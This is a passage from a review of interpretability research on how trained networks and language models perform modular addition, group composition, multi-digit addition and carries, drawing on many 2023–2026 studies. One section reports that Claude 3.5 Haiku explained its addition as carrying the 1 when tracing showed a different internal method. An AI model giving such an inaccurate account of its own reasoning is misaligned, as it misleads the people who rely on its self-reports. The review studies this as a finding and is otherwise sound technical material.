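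McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can differ in detail. They use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, which is to choose a few frequencies, score candidates with waves and add the scores. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, disputes even that the circuits differ. The researchers grouped the neurons that share a frequency and plotted the inputs to each group for every pair of numbers. A true clock would produce a circle, but both clock and pizza networks, including a trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, produced the filled disc expected of a pizza. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

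This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share a first step, but it doesn't explain why they break differently. With some circles removed, the pizza network failed when its inputs differed by particular amounts, and the clock network did not. Anyone predicting errors in a damaged network still needs to distinguish the two procedures, even if they share a name.

The claim that networks learn a single algorithm also extends to permutations, which are reorderings of a list. One permutation followed by another gives a third, so a network can learn to combine permutations much as it learns to add. Mathematicians call both systems groups. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied the 120 permutations of five objects and concluded that networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. This translation is called a representation. In modular addition, the matrices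 represent rotations of a circle.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case in which each permutation becomes +1 or −1. Most neurons sorted permutations into exact cosets, such as all those that put a given object in a given position. When the team removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. McCracken and colleagues treat this as support for their view, in which networks use exact cosets for permutations and approximate ones for addition.

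The coset account was incomplete, however. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier papers described individual neurons correctly but didn't explain how the neurons combine. In the new account, each neuron relies on one representation, which permutes a small set of vectors, and this also produces the cosets. They turned each explanation into a program that uses it and the network's weights to prove a minimum accuracy, similar in spirit to ARC's mechanistic estimates. Across 100 networks, the programs based on the coset account never proved an accuracy above 0%. The programs based on the new account proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but nothing for about half.

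A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because the program's assumptions may be too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also took a network that the coset account cannot describe and ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on it. The results were in the same direction as the original ones, so those interventions give the coset account only weak support.

Later theory supports using representations to describe what networks learn across different groups. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues prove that idealised training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, meaning one that doesn't split into smaller ones. In modular addition, that is a single frequency. The theorem covers every finite group, but only for two-layer networks that square the input to each neuron and train on every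 possible pair. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that, outside those idealised conditions, even a network with just one neuron does not always settle on one frequency.

There is strong evidence for a shared family of wave-based procedures for modular addition. The extension to all groups is still a conjecture, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge.

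### Is "approximate" the right word?

By the definitions used here, a network that answers all 3,481 pairs correctly is an exact algorithm for addition modulo 59. The "approximate" in the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes the cosets, not the answers.

The parts can be very rough. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks of 512 neurons with modulus 23 and found that each neuron gives a noisy signal at one frequency. The neurons' starting points are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs. The researchers call this a majority vote. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that even with random starting points, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that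 networks built from square waves, which jump between two values instead of varying smoothly, also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider.

In the example with frequencies 1 and 11, a further error of up to 0.11 in every logit can't change any answer. With frequency 1 alone, errors of 0.003 are enough to change an answer, and the margin shrinks with the square of the modulus. At modulus 1,000 the margin is about 0.00002, and storing the scores in a standard 16-bit format would round those of the right answer and its two neighbours to the same number. The formula would no longer single out the right answer, although it is mathematically exact.

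## Short sums in language models: a set of heuristics or an algorithm

A large language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. When it answers a sum without writing out its working, it has only one pass through its layers to find the result. Researchers largely agree on which layers do this, but disagree on how. Some describe a bag of heuristics, and others a version of the clock algorithm. Most of their evidence comes from models released between 2021 and 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

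### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations. They kept only prompts that had a single-token answer and that the model answered correctly.

They first used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. For example, they copied one component's output from a run on 21 + 17 into a run on 226 − 68 and measured how the probabilities of the two answers, 38 and 158, changed. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

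The team then found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (1.5% of the total) were enough to preserve most of the right answer's logit when the others were held at their average activity. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of answers in that range. Others respond to a particular digit or remainder, or to two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the inputs and pass information to later neurons.

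A few such rules can single out an answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180 and another boosts answers that end in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron that boosts answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would then put 158 ahead.

To classify the neurons, the researchers compared the prompts covered by each rule with the same number of prompts that the neuron responded to most strongly. They counted a match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

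Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules affect the model's answers. In one, the team switched off every neuron that matched a given rule. Accuracy on prompts covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the covered prompts correctly because other rules supported the right answer, and because some neurons stay inactive on prompts that their rule should cover. In the other, the team worked out which rules applied to a single prompt and switched off the neurons that matched them best. This impaired the model's performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

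The researchers also compared 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the failures. But together those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that wrong answers come mainly from weak support for the right answer. The evidence is limited because the difference was small and the measurement left out support for rival answers, which also affects the margin.

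The team examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training to see when the rules develop. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic came after 23,000 training steps, and the last copy came after 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, neurons that already followed their final rule accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. If the model ever used a different method, it had mostly stopped doing so by step 23,000.

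### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, computes a single sum. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features led to the answer and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

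For 36 + 59, they found two pathways that run in parallel:

| Stage | Rough pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a number near 57 | a number ending in 9 |
| Combination | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The features in the middle row work like entries in a lookup table, and the model has in effect memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers.

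A single neuron can't skip this middle stage, because it responds only to a weighted total of its inputs. If it responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Both pairs of sums contain the same inputs, so their weighted totals add up to the same amount.

The combination can be exact even though one pathway is rough. Suppose the network picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. Those numbers are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95. If the last digit is always right and the estimate is always off by less than 5, the procedure is an exact algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether Haiku meets these conditions for all two-digit sums.

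The two pathways would cause different errors if they failed:

- **The last digit is wrong.** The answer stays close to 95 but ends in the wrong digit, such as 94 or 98.
- **The estimate is wrong.** The answer still ends in 5 but is off by a multiple of ten. An estimate of 89 leads to 85, and an estimate of 101 leads to 105.

Someone who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so that answer alone doesn't reveal which method failed.

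An experiment on a different text produced the first kind of error. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which differs only in the last digit. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, so it is a general component and not a memory of 36 + 59.

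When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the tracing found the same two pathways in this longer conversation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately developed its own method of adding during training. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

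The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

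In all three, the vector for a number a closely follows a combination of nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For each period T, the numbers go around a circle once every T steps. The first quantity, a itself, adds a straight line. A circle and a line together make a helix, and the helix here combines four circles with one line.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then patched in a vector for the right one. The original vector raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.3. A vector rebuilt from the helix raised it by up to 7.2, and one rebuilt from a nine-term polynomial by only up to 3.1. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, so it is more than a compact list of stored values.

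They propose that GPT-J then adds with a form of the clock:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
3. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

For the second step, the researchers could see the helix for a + b appear but could not isolate the calculation that produces it. They suspect the network uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b explained less of the model's behaviour, so that model may use other methods as well.

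The straight line alone would not be accurate enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that explained 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). Yet adding positions along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit the helix. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The reason becomes clear if the candidates are scored with four waves of equal height, as in modular addition:

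| Distance from the right answer | Periods 2, 5 and 10 together | Period 100 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

An answer that is off by 10 matches the right one on the three short waves and differs only on the long wave, so a small disturbance is far more likely to cause an error of 10 than an error of 1. An answer that is off by 100 matches the right one on all four waves, so only the straight line or a longer wave can rule it out.

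GPT-J's logits tend to repeat every ten numbers, although its waves don't have equal heights. The logits are also generally higher for smaller answers, which explains why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failing to carry caused the errors instead. If so, errors of −10 should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they found no significant difference. They therefore attribute the errors to the final step, in which the network turns the helix into logits.

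### Errors in single digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a similar pattern of errors in longer sums. They gave Llama-3-8B 5,000 additions of seven numbers each, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In additions of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, so they were close to the right answer in digits but often not in value. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834.

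The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. It chose the wrong number in 6% of cases when the last digits differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If it were comparing two noisy estimates of size, it should make far fewer errors on pairs like 121 and 821 than on pairs like 121 and 122.

Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit from its own circle of ten positions. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Similar probes trained to read the whole number's value were right less than 1% of the time.

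To find out whether Llama-3-8B uses these circles, the researchers moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. In "375 + 0 =", for example, moving the tens digit from 7 to 2 should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in only 10% to 15% of cases, although it came close in about half. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the circles do have an effect. But the low success rate suggests the model also stores the number in other ways, or had already moved some of the information elsewhere.

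Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, report separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They could change a digit of the model's answer by intervening on the group for that digit.

These findings are easy to reconcile with the helix. The circle for the last digit is the circle with period 10. The circle for the tens digit is nearly the same as the one with period 100. The number 37 is 30% of the way around the tens-digit circle and 37% of the way around the period-100 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves describe decimal digits as a kind of helix.

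### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

Much of the evidence that language models do short sums with an algorithm also fits a set of heuristics, and vice versa. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of LLaMA-3-8B, nevertheless presents the two as opposing explanations.

In an idealised clock, a neuron's activity might follow a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5, with negative values set to zero. The prompts that activate it most are exactly the sums that end in 5, so Nikankin and colleagues' test would match it perfectly to the rule "the answer ends in 5". Removing the neuron would also do the most harm to sums ending in 5 or a nearby digit, much as in their first ablation experiment, so neither result can rule out a clock.

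Errors of 10 don't settle the question either, because they could come from a weak long wave on the helix or from a poor estimate in Haiku's rough pathway.

An algorithm differs from a bag of heuristics in how the rules relate to one another. In an algorithm, the neurons should jointly compute an intermediate result that later layers use, and changing that result should change the answer predictably, whatever the original inputs were. In a bag of heuristics, many rules contribute separately to the answer, so there is no shared result to change.

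*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around a circle of twelve months. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, take part in all these tasks. They form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum's position on a circle with one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Each neuron looks like a simple heuristic on its own, but together they carry out a coordinated calculation.

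Patching supports this account. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the expected month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected number or that number plus 100 (for example, 114 instead of 14) in over 60% of cases. Errors of 100 are expected when the circles agree and nothing separates answers that are 100 apart. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds in questions about months because the sums are always small.

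The same method showed that the model sometimes adds correctly but still gives a wrong answer. For month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the intermediate result into a sum revealed the right total (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model made its mistake when converting the total to a month.

The researchers could steer the model's answers by changing only the circles, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. This suggests that other signals also influence the answer.

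Periodic patterns alone are much weaker evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in the frequencies with which numbers appear in ordinary text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe usually identified a number's last digit in the transformer and did no better than chance in the LSTM.

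For small additions in Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence favours a coordinated procedure built from neurons that look like heuristics. It is an approximate algorithm, with 98% accuracy on two-digit sums. The evidence for such a procedure is weaker for other operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix captured less of what GPT-J uses for whole-number division and for multiplication by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues also found division neurons that promote small sets of seemingly unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7, which fits a bag of heuristics better than a clock algorithm.

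### The effect of selected prompts and tokens

Both sides of the dispute ran their patching experiments on prompts that the models answered correctly. This reduces noise in the results but can hide the causes of mistakes. If a model used an exact procedure for some sums and guessed the rest, studying its correct answers would mostly reveal the exact procedure.

GPT-J got only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues' additions right, so their analysis of its addition circuit, which covers only correct answers, leaves out more than three-quarters of the cases. The same model scored 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used smaller numbers and added the instruction "Output ONLY a number." The two teams may therefore have studied partly different behaviour.

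Selecting prompts that the model gets right also affects the main measure of success. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit for Llama-3-8B accounts for 96% of the model's performance, meaning how much of the right answer's logit the circuit preserves on those prompts. This doesn't measure whether the circuit would reproduce the model's mistakes.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, wrote the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found that many of the same neurons were important in all three. They also studied problems that Llama-3-8B solved as code or in words but got wrong as symbols. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected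 almost none.

This is strong evidence that the shared neurons control the answer, even on prompts that the model would otherwise get wrong. It is weaker evidence about how they compute it, because the copied activity may simply have carried over an answer that the successful run had already computed.

Llama-3 models store every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token, and most of these studies used only answers that fit in a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people's methods depend on separating numbers into digits, so models that read one digit per token might work differently.

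Fu and colleagues tested the effect of tokenisation by training models from scratch on addition alone. When numbers were split into several tokens, the models had to compute sums modulo 1,000 for each output token, and they developed circular representations. When each number was a single token, several strategies could work, and the one a model learned depended on the optimiser, the method used to adjust the weights. Results from single-token sums may therefore not carry over to other models.

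How a model represents digits seems to depend less on this choice. Levy and Geva found digit circles both in Llama-3-8B and in Mistral 7B, which uses one token per digit. Baeumel and colleagues found separate neuron groups for each digit position under both schemes. But writing one digit at a time adds a difficulty, because the model has to output the first digit of the answer before it has written the digits that determine whether a carry will change it.

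## Long addition and the carry

People adding on paper start from the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes from the left, so its first digit for 147 + 255 has to allow for a carry that starts two columns away. In the units column, 7 + 5 makes 12. The carried 1 raises the tens column from 9 to 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds column and raises it from 3 to 4, making the answer 402. If the model has already written a 3, it can't go back and change it.

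When two numbers are added, a column whose digits sum to 8 or less never sends a carry to the left, and one that sums to 10 or more always does. A column that sums to 9 passes on whatever carry arrives from its right. If the digits are random, one column in ten sums to 9, so checking one column to the right settles the carry 90% of the time, checking two settles it 99% of the time, and checking three 99.9%. However many columns a network checks, some sums have a longer run of columns that sum to 9.

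*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) tests diffusion models that can fill in the digits of an answer in any order, and shows that the order matters. The researchers trained a probe to find positions where the incoming carry could already be determined, and had the unchanged models fill in those digits first. PUMA went from 141 correct sums out of 180 to all 180, and LLaDA went from 165 to 179, but two other models got worse.

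### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one column ahead. They tested Mistral-7B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3, all released in 2023 or 2024.

When adding two numbers, let t be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right. The carry from that column is ⌊t/10⌋ if it receives no carry and ⌊(t + 1)/10⌋ if it receives a carry of 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If both formulas give the same carry, the proposed heuristic uses it. If they differ, the heuristic picks one of the two values at random.

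For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13. Both 1.3 and 1.4 round down to 1, so the heuristic correctly writes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the first digit. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9. The formulas give 0 and 1, so the heuristic writes 3 or 4 as the first digit with equal probability.

The researchers tested this on 100 sums for each pattern of carries. These are the 2025 results for the hundreds digit:

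| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carries | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| 9, with no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors are concentrated where the heuristic predicts. But all three models did much better than random choices, which would give about 50% accuracy in both of the last two rows. A general tendency to carry can't explain this, because it would raise accuracy in one row and lower it in the other. The models must be using some information from the units column. This is weakly supported by probes, which could read the units digit of the answer with up to 24% accuracy while Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were producing the hundreds digit, compared with 10% for guessing.

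An intervention on Gemma-2-9B showed that the column to the right affects the digit being written. Baeumel and colleagues copied the activity of neurons linked to the tens digit from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231, where they don't. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher (6) rose by 48.8 points.

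Adding more numbers makes one digit of lookahead less useful, because the carries can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, and the carry from the units could be anything from 0 to 3, so the carry from the tens could be 2 or 3. When k numbers with random digits are added, for k up to ten, the carry is uncertain in this way in (k − 1)/10 of columns. Choosing at random between the two possible carries gives the right first digit 95% of the time for two numbers, 85% for four and 55% for ten.

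Baeumel and colleagues give slightly higher figures, 97.4% for two numbers and 87.8% for four, because they treat all column sums as equally likely. They describe these figures as an upper bound. The models' accuracy closely followed the predicted decline and fell below it with eight or more numbers, but Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8% on two-number sums, which is above the bound.

When tokens hold several digits, the problem occurs where a carry crosses between tokens. Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it got all 100 sums like 246 + 155 right. A six-digit answer takes two tokens, so a carry may cross from the second to the first. In 111,382 + 111,634, the carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the thousands digit, which is in the first token. Llama-3-70B got that digit right in 48% of such sums, compared with 67% when the carry started in the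 hundreds and 79% when there was no carry.

A longer lookahead makes failures rare but doesn't eliminate them. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models. All ten versions correctly answered all 100 test sums at each length, but a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can make them fail. Five given columns all sum to 9 in only one of 100,000 random cases, so a test of this size could easily miss the problem.

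### Estimating the carry and rounding down

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity. It mainly studies Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

For any column, let r₁ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry potential is

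Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Rounding the carry potential Φ down always gives the correct carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits sum to 5, and adding the carry makes the first digit of the answer 6.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the network's estimate of Φ contains random noise:

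estimated potential = Φ + ε, where ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

carry used = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

They call this the noisy quantisation model. The carry is wrong whenever the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of an error is approximately

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that are too low and the second covers those that are too high. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives:

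| Carry potential | Distance from a whole number | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.98 or 1.02 | 0.02 | 34% |
| 0.95 or 1.05 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.90 or 1.10 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.50 or 1.50 | 0.50 | about 10⁻²³ |

A graph of these probabilities looks like a row of bathtubs, with steep sides at the whole numbers and a flat bottom between them. Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors followed this pattern. The best fit to the error rate had σ ≈ 0.05 and R² = 0.80. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.05) and in Gemma-3-4B on 10-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.07), with an R² of about 0.7 for both.

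The model predicts where errors happen better than how many there are. With random digits, the fractional part of Φ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model predicts an average error rate of about 0.8σ, or 4% per digit. At that rate, about two-thirds of ten-digit sums would be entirely correct, but Qwen3-4B got only 28.1% right in the 2026 tests. There must be another source of error, or the noise must sometimes be much larger than the fitted value.

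Noise also increases with the number of addends. The fitted σ was 0.05 for three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the bathtub no longer has a flat bottom, and even a potential of 0.5 leads to an error about 5% of the time.

The noise model can explain why the models in the lookahead study did better than chance. For 256 + 142, the potential is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, and for 147 + 255 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. Both are close to 1, but the units column shifts the estimate toward the correct side of 1. With σ = 0.05 and random units digits, a model would get the hundreds digit right in about 68% of sums where the tens sum to 9 and the units produce a carry, and in 76% where they don't. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The close match may be luck, because the noise level comes from a different model.

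Sums such as 150 + 251 would be a better test. The tens digits sum to 10, so a model with one-digit lookahead should always carry correctly. But the potential is only 1.01, so with σ = 0.05 a noisy estimate would miss the carry about 42% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues' tests mix such sums with easier ones, where the tens digits sum to 11 or more.

### Reading the right digit from a wrong answer

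Of the wrong digits that Wen and colleagues analysed, 93% were off by one. This suggests that when the network gets a digit wrong, it has usually added the column's digits correctly but got the carry wrong. A probe supports this. On a set of answers, half of them wrong, it read the exact column sum, a number from 0 to 27, with 89% accuracy.

Other probes read the correct output digit with 94.9% accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8%. These figures include cases where the model answered correctly, so they overstate how well the probes work when it fails. In a more direct test, replacing the model's digit with the probe's corrected 32% of the wrong digits. The network's activity therefore often still contained the right answer, though the probe usually failed to recover it.

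The researchers then used two probes to check the model's answers as it wrote them. One reads the last digit of the column sum, and the other estimates the carry potential. For example, if the probes give 4 and 1.5, the carry should be 1 and the output digit 5, so the check would change a 6 to a 5. If the estimated potential is instead 1.95, the check accepts both 5 and 6, because it allows for an error of 0.1 in the estimate.

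This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% on digits and from 28.1% to 32.4% on whole sums. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. Without the allowance of 0.1, it corrected 44% of the wrong digits but made so many right ones wrong that whole-sum accuracy fell to 23.2%. The method is least useful close to whole numbers, where most carry errors occur.

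Supplying the true carry and using the probe only for the column sum gave 96.0% of digits correct. Supplying the true column sum and using the probe for the carry gave 90.5%. The carry is therefore harder to recover, at least for these probes.

There is less evidence that the network computes its answer from a continuous carry potential. Wen and colleagues changed the output digit by pushing the final layer's vector towards a higher carry. Answers near a boundary needed a smaller push, as a continuous potential would predict. But the final layer's vector directly determines the logits, so moving it from a typical "4" towards a typical "5" should change the answer regardless of how the network computed the carry.

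Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, intervened earlier in the process, trying to make Olmo-3-7B continue a written sum as if one carry had been different, while leaving the other digits alone. Probes could read the carries as the model worked. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and copying whole vectors from another sum never succeeded. These failures show that researchers can't necessarily control a carry that probes can read. They don't rule out a continuous carry signal, because the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

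### Close carries and misaligned numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study published in February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues looked for similar errors in larger commercial models. They asked each model to add 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and to give only the answer. Every model except one that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer.

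Most of the wrong answers fitted one of two patterns:

- **Close carry error.** The first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or it is one too low and that column totals 10. The total includes any carry into the column. For 11 + 19 = 30, any answer in the twenties counts.
- **Misalignment error.** The first six or more digits match the sum that results from shifting one of the numbers sideways by up to ten places. For 555,555 + 123,456, the correct answer is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006.

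Together, the two patterns covered more than half of each model's errors:

| Model | Share of errors explained | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

The close-carry pattern is unlikely to arise by chance, since a random wrong digit would fit it only about 2% of the time. But these shares describe the wrong answers after the fact. They don't measure error reproduction, because they don't predict which sums a model will get wrong.

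Close carries also link this study to the noise model. When a column totals 9, the carry potential for the column to its left is between 0.9 and 1. When it totals 10, the potential is between 1 and 1.1. So when two numbers are added, a close carry means a potential within 0.1 of the threshold. This doesn't rule out one-digit lookahead, which also fails at some close carries, when a column's digits sum to 9 and an incoming carry raises the total to 10.

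The two errors differ greatly in size. A close carry error usually gives a near miss, even when several digits are wrong. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the correct sum of three 12-digit numbers is 1,315,288,899,060, and the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The carry potential at the first wrong digit was 0.899, so there was no carry, but the model added one. It then wrote zeros, which kept the answer within one part in ten million of the correct sum. Baeumel and colleagues saw the same behaviour in smaller sums. A model that wrongly starts the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3 tends to write 391, which is closer to the correct 401 than 301 is.

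A misalignment of one place makes one number ten times too large relative to the other, which may change nearly every digit of the sum. Bie and colleagues counted how many single-digit changes would correct each wrong answer. For numbers of 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers formed two clusters. Answers in the first cluster needed few changes, and many were close carry errors. Answers in the second needed many changes, often because the model had misaligned the numbers. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

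Misalignment is partly related to how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group. GPT-4o's and Claude Opus 4.1's misalignment errors also followed a three-digit cycle, and their most common shift was three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit per token, showed no such cycle and usually shifted by one place. They also tended to misalign numbers more often, so longer tokens may help if they are all the same length.

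### How small error rates add up

Bie and colleagues also tested whether a model's close carry errors are independent of one another. Suppose a sum has n close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, whatever happened before. If it makes no other mistakes, its chance of getting the whole sum right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five is a close carry. A 20-digit sum therefore has about 4 of them, a 75-digit sum 15 and a 100-digit sum 20. The formula then gives these chances of a correct answer:

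| Error rate per close carry | 20 digits | 75 digits | 100 digits |
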